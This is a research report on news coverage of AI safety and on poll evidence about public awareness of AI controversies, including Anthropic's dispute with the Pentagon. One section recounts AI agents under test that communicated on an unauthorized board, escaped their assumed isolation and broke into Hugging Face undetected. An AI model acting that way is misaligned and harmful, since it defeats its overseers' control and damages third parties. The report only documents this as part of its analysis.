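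*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) is the only one of these studies to cover 2026. Sanchis wrote it for CARMA, a company that analyses news coverage for corporate communications departments. She found that coverage of military uses of AI surged when war broke out between the United States and Iran and remained high despite a ceasefire at the end of June. Her data also end in June, so they cannot show whether the ceasefire affected coverage.

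No published data series appears to track news coverage or search volume through the AI incidents and disputes of July to November 2026, so it is too early to say how quickly attention fell after any of them. Search data would help because people choose what to search for. The data would need careful interpretation, though, since many people who search for "ChatGPT" or "Claude" simply want to use the product.

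### How much of the coverage concerns safety

Findings about how the news media cover AI safety depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most useful figures. The researchers gathered 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. When the researchers checked its sorting against 300 harms they had classified by hand, it scored 0.90 out of 1.

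The category closest to this report's subject is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers models with dangerous capabilities but also models that work badly. It appeared in 20.0% of American articles reporting harms, 21.4% of Israeli ones, and a smaller share in the other four countries. Even if the share had been 21.4% in all six countries, only about 2,650 of the 31,252 articles, or one in twelve, would have dealt with it.

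Other harms got more coverage. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered effects on jobs, equality, culture or the environment, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse. Misuse includes cyberattacks, which many people would call a safety problem, so a broader definition of safety would considerably raise its share. The percentages can't simply be added, however, because one article can report several harms.

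The sample also leaves out most paywalled journalism, because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified. It is probably closer to what a casual reader finds for free than to what a subscriber to an elite newspaper reads.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, applied a similar method to 27 countries, with six categories of their own. Existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. This only weakly confirms the first result, because both papers use the same database for the same period and presumably share many articles.

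Earlier coverage also rarely mentioned threats to humanity. Vicsek and colleagues closely analysed 208 articles published in their three newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022, and only a few mentioned such a threat. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings, such as systems that were clumsy or fell short of their makers' promises. Chuan and colleagues found that journalists wrote about misuse, privacy and job losses in fairly specific terms, but were vague about AI escaping control or threatening human existence.

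The press has become more critical since then. Sanchis analysed 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories published between January and June 2026. She classed 28% as negative about AI, up from 13% in 2025, while the positive share fell from 57% to 47%. The share of AI governance coverage about audits and testing rose from 6% to 17%, but the share about safety research stayed at 3%. The comparison is rough because part of the change could come from a different mix of articles and countries. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives the 2025 sample as 12,000 articles from 37 countries and territories.

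The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from news reports. According to this database, AI incidents are getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news, because overall AI coverage has grown faster. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD sorted the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and found that some had gained attention while others had lost it or received it only intermittently.

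### How political leaning changes the story

Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of right-wing outlets' articles on harms and 36.2% of left-wing outlets'. Right-wing outlets wrote about people in power making AI "woke" or using it to suppress conservative views, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud.

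The researchers noticed no such partisan language in coverage of the safety of the systems themselves, though the emphasis differed. Left-wing outlets focused on weak safeguards that users could easily bypass, while right-wing outlets wrote more about loss of control and human extinction. By Zaller's reasoning, the subject had not yet become partisan by late 2024 because readers had been given few party cues about it. The right-wing group contained only about 460 articles, so its percentages are less reliable than the others.

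### Whose voices the coverage carries

People from business have dominated AI news for as long as researchers have studied it. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Most of the articles took industry concerns as their starting point, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. Brennen and Nielsen thought such coverage made AI look like a private commercial matter and obscured what governments could do about it. American newspapers of the same period were similar. Of the 399 articles that Chuan and colleagues read, 143 had business as their main topic, compared with 96 for science and technology and 49 for politics.

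Later researchers have measured sources in different ways. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 2,594 articles from the two years before ChatGPT's launch, drawn from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Coders recorded every interpretation of AI in the articles and who put it forward, and 62.6% came from the journalists themselves. The table shows how often other groups appear in four of the studies. The studies count different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

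| Study | What the figures count | Business | Scientists and other experts | Politicians and regulators | Activists and campaign groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues, 2009–2018 | Articles citing the group | 65% | 29% (scientists only) | Few | Not counted |
| Zai and colleagues, 2020–2022 | Interpretations of AI | 13% | 18% | 3% | 3% at most |
| Vicsek and colleagues, 2021–2022 | Articles citing the group | 75% | 64% | 17% | 4% |
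| Sanchis, January–June 2026 | Commentators in AI coverage | 55% | 14% (academics only) | 22% | 3% |

Zai and colleagues also analyzed their articles by computer. Politicians ranked first, with 32.8% of the voices, compared with 3.2% in the hand coding. The software counted anyone an article described as doing something, even if the article did not report their opinion. Large automated studies can therefore make politicians seem much more vocal than they are.

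An article's tone is associated with the sources it cites. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources set the tone, since a reporter who wants to write an enthusiastic product story will naturally call the manufacturer. The sample also suggests that the people most likely to raise a safety problem seldom get into the news. Former company employees appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, and most of those were mainly critical. Activists appeared in eight, seven of which were critical.

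Academics have been more prominent than companies on opinion pages, at least in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company representatives 15, politicians 14, non-governmental organisations 10, and authors from both business and academia four. From 2022 the writers put more emphasis on near-term risks. The paper concluded that an academic elite was leading the debate while politicians were fairly quiet. The sample is small, but the finding fits the idea of an elite dispute well. Swedish voters usually look to their parties for guidance, and the parties had offered little on AI.

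João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. In *Less hype, more drama*, a summary of the work published by the University of Manchester, Magalhães writes that journalists did not simply hype AI, as critics often complain, but often wrote about conflict and uncertainty and compared AI to nuclear weapons. However, they treated its arrival as inevitable, which he thinks served the interests of the large technology companies, and they gave too little space to people who want to resist it. Readers who believe AI is inevitable may have less reason to follow debates about how to regulate it.

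A safety controversy can nevertheless change which companies get into the news. Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, second only to OpenAI's 21%, after it clashed with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Sanchis points out that Anthropic had presented itself as the safety-minded company for years without attracting much notice, and that the open conflict changed this. This fits Schattschneider's argument that conflict draws in an audience. However, these figures are based on mentions of a company's name, so an article about its share price counts as much as one about its safeguards.

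### Who sees the coverage

Nearly all of these studies examine written articles, many of them in elite newspapers, but most people get their news in other ways. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories, carried out early in the year. Social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news, at 54%, followed by television at 52% and news organisations' websites and apps at 51%. Only 17% of people in a group of 20 countries paid for online news.

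Elite newspapers may still reach people who never read them, because other journalists take up their stories. None of the content analyses above measured television bulletins, so it is unknown how much AI safety news reaches television this way. That is a large gap, since television is still the main source of news for people aged 45 and over.

On social media, people often come across news by accident. X and YouTube are the only large networks that more than half of users consider a useful way to get news. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most people say they see news only while there for other reasons. Of those who get news on social media, only 36% say they always or often click through to the original story. The others presumably see a headline or a short clip, which may be enough to remember a dispute about an AI company but not what it was about.

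Podcasts have time for the long explanations required to understand a dispute over model testing. Sanchis found that AI was becoming a more common subject on the world's 100 most popular podcasts, where chief executives often made their case at length. But only 11% of people in the Reuters Institute survey listen to news podcasts each week. That figure probably misses some of the audience, since many podcasts are now videos that people watch on YouTube.

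News audiences as a whole have also become less attentive. The share of people who call themselves very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to 46% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of casual users, who typically look at the news about once a week and have little interest in it, grew from 16% to 25%. The Reuters Institute also found that 42% sometimes or often avoid the news, the same as in 2025 but up from 29% in 2017. Most of these people still see some news, and they may be avoiding wars and scandals more than stories about technology.

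In an American poll in late March 2026, people under 35 were as likely to say they were not following the Iran war at all as to say they followed it mainly through news websites and apps. A dispute about AI safeguards is unlikely to reach more people than the war did.

A calculation with partly invented numbers illustrates how quickly an audience shrinks. Of 100 adults, 51 use news websites or apps. If a third of them (17) came across a story about a safety dispute there, and half of those read beyond the headline, eight or nine of the 100 would have read about the dispute. Television and social media would reach more people, but with much overlap, because those who follow the news closely tend to use several sources.

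### Whether people take in what they see

Article counts may be a poor measure of what people think, because readers skip stories, forget them or disagree with them. Sanchis's work, which combines an analysis of articles with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, offers some support for this. Coverage of autonomous weapons was overwhelmingly negative, yet more than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with them. Public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% between 2025 and 2026, while the coverage gave readers fewer reasons to trust it. Sanchis suspects that people were judging AI more by their own daily use of it than by the headlines.

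That would fit Zucker's argument about direct experience. But daily use cannot explain the result on autonomous weapons, which hardly anyone in the survey can have encountered. On that question, people may have relied on their existing views on defence, or answered a question they had never considered.

Vicsek and colleagues also caution that audiences rarely adopt a journalist's framing unchanged, since education, values and experience affect how they interpret it. Agenda-setting, however, concerns which issues people consider important, rather than their opinions about them. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck, who found that the public came to see issues as more important over time when the traditional news media covered them heavily. Coverage of issues low on the media's agenda had no such effect. If the same holds for AI, the subject as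 a whole may get enough coverage to influence people's priorities, while the safety of AI systems, at no more than one AI article in twelve, may not.

The objection is therefore strongest against inferring public interest from heavy coverage, since thousands of articles may repeatedly reach the same few million attentive readers. Light coverage is better evidence of low public awareness, because people are unlikely to have heard of a dispute that almost no outlet reported, except by word of mouth or on social media. Finding out how many people noticed a heavily covered dispute requires asking them.

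## How many people heard about particular AI safety controversies

In many polls about a controversy, pollsters don't ask whether respondents had heard of it. They describe the dispute and ask who was right, so the results include people who first learned of it from the poll. Fewer polls measure awareness, and their questions differ so much in wording that the figures are hard to compare.

### The warnings of 2023 and Sam Altman's dismissal

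On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

In early April YouGov asked Americans several differently worded questions about a pause. Between 58% and 61% supported one, and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults the same month, counted neutral answers separately, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Pollsters have to explain such a proposal before asking about it, so these results can't show how many people had already heard of the letter.

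In the week before the letter, Pew surveyed 10,701 adults about ChatGPT, which had launched less than four months earlier. It found that 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, 39% had heard a little, and 42% had heard nothing. Probably few of that last group came across a story about Elon Musk and an AI letter. Awareness of the letter in its first days was therefore unlikely to be much above half, and it may have been far lower.

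Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Soon after, Rethink Priorities showed American adults the exact statement, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. But again, agreeing with a statement in a survey is not evidence of having seen it in the news.

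The third big story of 2023 began on 17 November, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Many commentators treated the episode as a test of whether a non-profit board could restrain a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

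People had to know what OpenAI was to follow that story. In a March 2026 survey by Alvarez and colleagues (Caltech, 2026), 74% of registered voters said they had heard of the company. The share was presumably lower in 2023. Anyone who did not know the name would have taken the dismissal and reinstatement for ordinary business news.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

There is much better evidence on the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Robbins (2026), in *Anthropic and US Government Split Is a Marketing Lesson*, writes that the dispute came to a head in February after reports that the military had used Claude in its operation in Venezuela.

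Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant broader access or lose the contract, and that the company declined. By early March the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in the autumn, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

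The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on 25 February, while Hegseth was still issuing threats. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 12% of adults had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Most of the remaining 32% presumably chose a middle answer such as "some". ITIF published the results without the exact question.

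Twelve percent is about 32 million adults, many times the number of officials, company staff, researchers and journalists who deal with AI for a living. In that sense, the dispute had already spread beyond the elite before the Pentagon acted. But it had received very little attention compared with a war. In April, Marquette Law School (2026) found that 76% of adults had read or heard a lot about the war with Iran, 21% a little, and 3% nothing.

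Both polls offered an answer containing "a lot", so this is one of the fairer comparisons available. It still makes the dispute look somewhat smaller than it was, because Marquette's respondents apparently had no option between "a lot" and "a little", and anyone who had heard a fair amount would probably have chosen "a lot". The war had also been in the news for weeks by then, while the Anthropic dispute was just reaching its height.

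### Taking sides without having heard

The ITIF poll found much firmer opinions about principles than about the dispute itself. Of those polled, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 67% said that private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even against the government's wishes. People were less sure about the Pentagon's tools. Three in ten had no view on supply chain risk designations, and one in five had none on using emergency laws to force a company to comply.

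Half of those who were aware of the dispute called it government overreach to penalise Anthropic, and 35% called it necessary for national security. Among all adults the figures were 47% and 29%. Suppose that "aware" means the 44% who did not answer "not much" or "nothing at all", which ITIF does not spell out. The answers of the other 56% then follow from the totals:

overreach: (47 − 0.44 × 50) / 0.56 ≈ 45%

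necessary: (29 − 0.44 × 35) / 0.56 ≈ 24%

On this assumption, more than two-thirds of people who had heard little or nothing about the dispute still took a side, and they favoured Anthropic by a wider margin than those who had heard more about it. They were probably basing their answers on the question's wording, as Sturgis and Smith found people do with issues they have never heard of.

Pollsters asked about the dispute again within two weeks, after the Pentagon had acted. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Respondents read that Anthropic limits military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. In response, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% with Hegseth, and 21% were not sure.

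In total, 78% of voters took a side. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, which began the day after this one ended, only 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. If the two groups of voters were alike, at least three in ten took a side in a dispute involving a company whose name they would not have recognised. The true number could be higher, since some voters who had heard of Anthropic must have been among the 21% without a view.

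This also explains how polls on the same dispute can seem to contradict each other. Robbins, who writes for a marketing agency, reports that 48% of the 1,000 respondents to the agency's March survey approved of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, 24% disapproved and 28% were unsure. That looks like the reverse of the Change Research result, but 56% of the agency's respondents also worried, at least somewhat, that the case could discourage technology companies from speaking up about dangerous military uses.

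"Supply chain risk" sounds like a technical finding, and respondents who don't know why the Pentagon used the label have little reason to object to it. The Change Research question described Anthropic sympathetically, as a company trying to prevent misuse. When few people know the facts of a dispute, respondents get most of them from the pollster's summary, so a campaigner on either side could commission a poll showing that the country agrees with them.

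Two other March polls did not mention Anthropic in their questions. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March which of two views came closer to their own. Of these, 44% said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use AI tools any way it wants. Another 32% were not sure, even though respondents could answer without having heard anything about Anthropic.

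Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters through a web panel from 6 to 8 March. Demand Progress published the main results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), which gives no figure for awareness of the dispute. Fifty-three percent of respondents thought the government should not be able to compel companies to provide unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% thought the same about analysing citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns on civil liberties, and its headline was hostile to the administration.

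### Whether the parties split

Zaller's theory implies that voters divide by party after their leaders do, starting with attentive voters. The polls fit this reasonably well. In the February poll, Republicans who were aware of the dispute were almost evenly split, with 44% calling the penalty necessary, 39% calling it overreach and 16% unsure. In March, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic, while 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth.

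Between the two polls, the administration went from threats to a formal designation and a court case, so Republican voters had more time to learn which side their leaders were on. But the question also changed from Morning Consult's, which asked about penalising a company, to Change Research's, which named Hegseth. Republicans who knew nothing else about the matter could work out their party's position from his name. The Economist/YouGov poll found that 72% of citizens had an opinion of Hegseth, compared with the 47% of voters who had heard of Anthropic.

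Some of the shift may also come from comparing Republican adults who had heard of the controversy with all Republican voters. A pollster could separate these explanations by randomly giving half the sample a version of the question without Hegseth's name.

### What people said in their own words

Open-ended questions are a harder test of what people know, because respondents can't repeat the pollster's summary. From 23 March to 3 April, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies played questions to 1,087 adults and recorded their spoken answers. According to its report *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), most had little to say about particular AI companies because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

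Several people brought up Anthropic's position on military and surveillance uses, and they approved of it. A 62-year-old Democratic woman from Ohio said that hearing about the company's refusal to give in to the White House had made her think better of it than of its rivals. This is strong evidence that she was aware of the dispute, since she recalled it, had the main point right and had changed her opinion of the company because of it.

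"Several" of 1,087 respondents could mean anything from under 1% to a few percent. Other answers probably followed a question that described the dispute, in which case they show how people react to it rather than what they remembered. Still, the result fits the other surveys. A month after Hegseth's ultimatum, a minority could discuss the dispute, and most people could not say how AI companies differed.

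### Recognising a name and changing an app

Recognising a company's name is the most basic form of awareness. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, 47% of respondents recognised Anthropic's name, compared with 74% for OpenAI and at least 92% for each of the large technology companies on the list. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight found that 51% of adults had heard of Claude.

The two figures can't be read as a four-point rise. The March survey covered registered voters, who tend to follow the news more than other adults, and asked about the company. The June survey covered all adults and asked about the product. Many people know a product without knowing who makes it, and some might recognise "Claude" only because it is a man's first name. Anthropic also released new models in the spring that drew separate coverage. To find out how much recognition came from the dispute, a pollster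 would have needed to ask the same question in January and March.

There is some evidence that people acted on the controversy, which is something surveys measure badly. Briefly's *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to No. 1 on app stores*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, says that Claude became the top free app in both Apple's and Google's stores during the dispute. It also says that supporters covered the pavement outside Anthropic's headquarters with chalk slogans, and it finds no significant boycott of the company.

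An app can top the download chart even if only a small share of the population downloads it, because the stores rank apps against each other on recent demand. If a hypothetical 400,000 Americans a day downloaded Claude for a week, that would be 2.8 million people, or about 1% of adults. Some of them would have been curious about an app they kept seeing at the top of the chart, and others would have tried it once and gone back to ChatGPT. A short climb up the charts shows that the dispute prompted some people to download Claude quickly, but it doesn't show that they switched. That would require knowing how many were still using Claude months later and had stopped using a competitor.

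Even so, the result is unusual for an AI safety controversy. A chatbot user who approved of Anthropic's stand could act on it in a minute, for free. The public had no comparable way to respond to the 2023 warnings, since no company offered a product from a laboratory that had paused. The government's switch away from Anthropic was probably larger, because its designation shut the company out of federal agencies and their suppliers. As with the hospital chains in the invented Corvane case, a few institutions can matter more to a company than many members of the public.

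### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed at first.

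Specialists saw the break-in as one of the most important events of the year, because researchers had warned for years about systems that would get out of a test environment and act against their makers' wishes. How everyone else saw it is much less clear. Two months later, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), the Reuters story on its own September poll, used the break-in as background to explain why people might be worried about AI, but gave no figure for how many had heard of it.

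Awareness of the break-in would be hard to measure because few people outside software know Hugging Face, and "hacked into another company's systems" describes many news stories. If a pollster asked whether people had heard that AI agents broke into a company's computers, some would say yes while thinking of an ordinary data theft.

One remedy is to ask half the sample about the real incident and the other half about an invented one that sounds similar. Suppose 30% claim to have heard of the real break-in and 12% claim to have heard of the invented one. If people who missed the real story make false claims at the same rate, 12%, then

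true awareness = (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.20

and a third of the apparent awareness disappears. The correction depends on the invented incident being just as believable as the real one, which is difficult to judge beforehand.

### The September warnings

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over concerns that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, echoed the warning and put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies were meanwhile calling for slower development, more oversight and stricter safety standards.

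Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over the four days ending Sunday 20 September. Lange reports that 69% said they had followed news of these calls. His article does not give the question's exact wording, the answer options, or a separate figure for the resignation.

Most of the poll's other questions were about opinions. Seventy-three percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Fifty-five percent said a slowdown would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. When asked to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries.

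Thirty-nine percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Another 11% called the effect positive, and the remaining half were unsure or did not answer. The three-point rise is within the margin of error for comparing two polls of about this size, so the September warnings may not have changed public opinion of AI.

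The published figures do not show how many of the 69% who followed the news of the calls were also among the 68% who had a view on whether slowing down would be good or bad. The February poll on Anthropic suggests that many people who had not followed the news would answer anyway.

### Why 69% and 12% cannot be compared directly

The 12% for the Pentagon dispute includes only people who chose the strongest answer, "a lot", while the 69% for the September calls seems to include everyone who said they had followed the news at all. Because the scales and cutoffs differ, the figures don't show that nearly six times as many people noticed the September calls as noticed the Pentagon dispute.

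A closer comparison would count everyone in the February poll who had heard anything about the Pentagon dispute. At least 44% had heard more than "not much", but ITIF combines the people who said "not much" with those who had heard nothing, and together they make up 56%. If 30 of those 56 points were "not much", 74% of adults had heard at least something about the dispute, more than the 69% for the slowdown calls. If only 10 points were "not much", the total would be 54%. ITIF did not publish the split, so the dispute could have been either better or less well known than the calls.

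The Pentagon dispute was also a narrower subject, with one company and one set of demands, whereas "major AI companies were calling for a slowdown" could match almost any story about an AI executive voicing alarm. Someone who had seen Hubinger's estimate, or a clip of a chief executive talking about the dangers, could reasonably say yes. Respondents also learn the news from the question itself, so some may say yes rather than admit they missed something important.

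Overclaiming could account for part of the 69%, but probably not for most of it. With the correction used above, the true share would be 66% if one in ten of the people who missed the news said they had followed it, 54% if one in three did, and 38% if half did. Respondents don't usually make false claims at a rate as high as half, even about plausible-sounding subjects, so probably between half and two-thirds of adults had come across the slowdown calls in some form. Almost nothing is known about how many could have named the companies that made them.

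The table sets out the awareness figures so far, with the form of each question.

| Subject | Survey | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | ITIF, February 2026, 1,976 adults | Had heard "a lot" | 12% |
| The same dispute | ITIF, February 2026, 1,976 adults | Gave an answer other than "not much" or "nothing at all" | 44% |
| The company name Anthropic | Caltech, March 2026, 2,187 registered voters | Picked the name from a list | 47% |
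| The company name OpenAI | Caltech, March 2026, 2,187 registered voters | Picked the name from a list | 74% |
| The product name Claude | Verasight, June 2026, adults | Had heard of it | 51% |
| AI companies' calls for a slowdown | Lange, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Said they had followed the news | 69% |
| The war with Iran, for comparison | Marquette Law School, April 2026, adults | Had read or heard "a lot" | 76% |

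### Controversies that nobody polls

Pollsters choose their subjects from the news, and clients usually have a reason to care about the polls they pay for. ITIF commissioned its survey in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. In March The Economist and YouGov asked nine questions about Iran and two about military uses of AI. A dispute over how a company tested its model is unlikely to prompt a poll question if only three newspapers cover it for a day.

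Polls leave out the disputes that pollsters never asked about, and those are probably the least known. Suppose there were 50 AI safety controversies in a year and pollsters asked about five of them. If average awareness was 45% for those five and 5% for the other 45, the average for all 50 would be 9%, but someone who looked only at the polls would estimate 45%.

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. This suggests strong feeling among people already engaged with the subject, but it doesn't show how much the public knew, since all of the signers could have come from the elite.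 Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement criticises a single company, which about half of Americans had not heard of in the spring.

The other case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state filed the suit on 16 November and called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit may do more than the break-in to make the incident known, because hearings and rulings will bring it back into the news for years. A single poll in the first week would miss this later attention, and it could also overstate the suit's lasting reach if people forgot about it by January.

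Repeated polls would capture both effects, but the evidence on the Pentagon dispute also lacks them. The February survey was taken about a week before the formal designation, and the appeals court ruled seven months later. Awareness may have doubled in March and faded by summer, as Downs would expect, or it may have kept rising with each new ruling. Asking ITIF's question again in March and September would have shown which happened.

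### What the best-known cases had in common

Only two of these controversies have reliable awareness figures, so any pattern between them is a guess. Both can be explained in one sentence without technical terms. In one, a company refused to let the army use its AI for killer robots and spying, and in the other, the companies building AI asked for a slowdown. The Hugging Face break-in takes longer to explain, because people need to know what an agent is, what a test environment is for and why it matters that the agents left it.

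In both cases, companies also did something people don't expect of companies. Anthropic put a $200 million contract at risk, and firms that profit from AI asked for limits on it. A warning from a campaigner is less surprising, which may be one reason a safety researcher's resignation alone tends to get less news coverage than a statement by the researcher's employer.

Well-known people also draw attention to a controversy, but much of the audience has already made up its mind about the person and may learn little about the safety question. In the Slingshot Strategies interviews, strong feelings about Elon Musk largely determined what respondents thought of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. In the Change Research poll, party loyalty seems to have shaped answers in a similar way once the question named Hegseth. The September calls, by contrast, had support from both Bernie Sanders,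 the progressive senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, so voters had less of a party signal to follow.

Respondents in the Slingshot Strategies interviews reacted most strongly to a different kind of controversy, Grok's sharing of sexualised images of women and minors. People across the usual dividing lines were horrified, and one woman said that everyone responsible should be in jail. They were answering a question about the incident, so their reactions don't show that they already knew of it. The reactions suggest that an AI controversy with identifiable victims and an obvious wrong can get a response from people who have little to say about autonomous weapons policy.

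None of these features guarantees attention. By 25 February the Pentagon dispute had a simple story, a famous antagonist and a surprising company, but only one adult in eight had heard a lot about it. Altman's dismissal was dramatic, was quickly reversed and concerned the maker of the best-known AI product in the world. To test whether such features matter, researchers would have to rate many controversies, including dull ones, on these features beforehand and then ask the same awareness question about each.

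## What people worry about and how highly they rank it

Polls about AI in general are far more common than polls about particular controversies, and nearly all of the general polls find more Americans worried than enthusiastic. It is much less clear whether that worry is related to safety disputes, or whether people would rank AI above the cost of living as a concern.

### How widespread the worry is

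Pew has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
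|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came in the eight months after December 2022, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT and prominent scientists published their warnings, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Since then the share who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, and neither Sam Altman's dismissal nor the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic seems to have changed it. The two-point rise in the latest year is too small to distinguish from chance.

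Other pollsters found opinion of AI getting worse during the same year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. Most of the net change came from the group with no opinion, which shrank from 18% to 11%. According to Semafor, polling by Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes.

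The Pew and Quinnipiac results most likely differ because Pew offered a middle answer. Someone who went from mildly hopeful to mildly worried could truthfully answer "equally both" each time. Quinnipiac offered only good or harm, so the same change would show up in its figures.

Question wording also affects how negative the public looks at a given time. In early March, The Economist and YouGov polled people about AI's effects on society (YouGov, 2026), while Fox News asked voters, in a poll published in April, whether AI mostly helps or hurts in various areas of life (Balara, 2026).

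| Poll in 2026 | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Society, over the next 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Themselves, over the next 20 years | 31% | 23% |
| YouGov, March | Society | 47% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% |
| Balara, April (voters) | People's daily lives | 38% | 33% |
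| Balara, April (voters) | Their own lives | 30% | 26% |

This table could support the claim that most Americans expect harm from AI or that fewer than a third do, depending on which figure is used. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", which lowered the shares who answered positive or negative. In both polls that asked about society and about people's own lives, respondents were more pessimistic about society.

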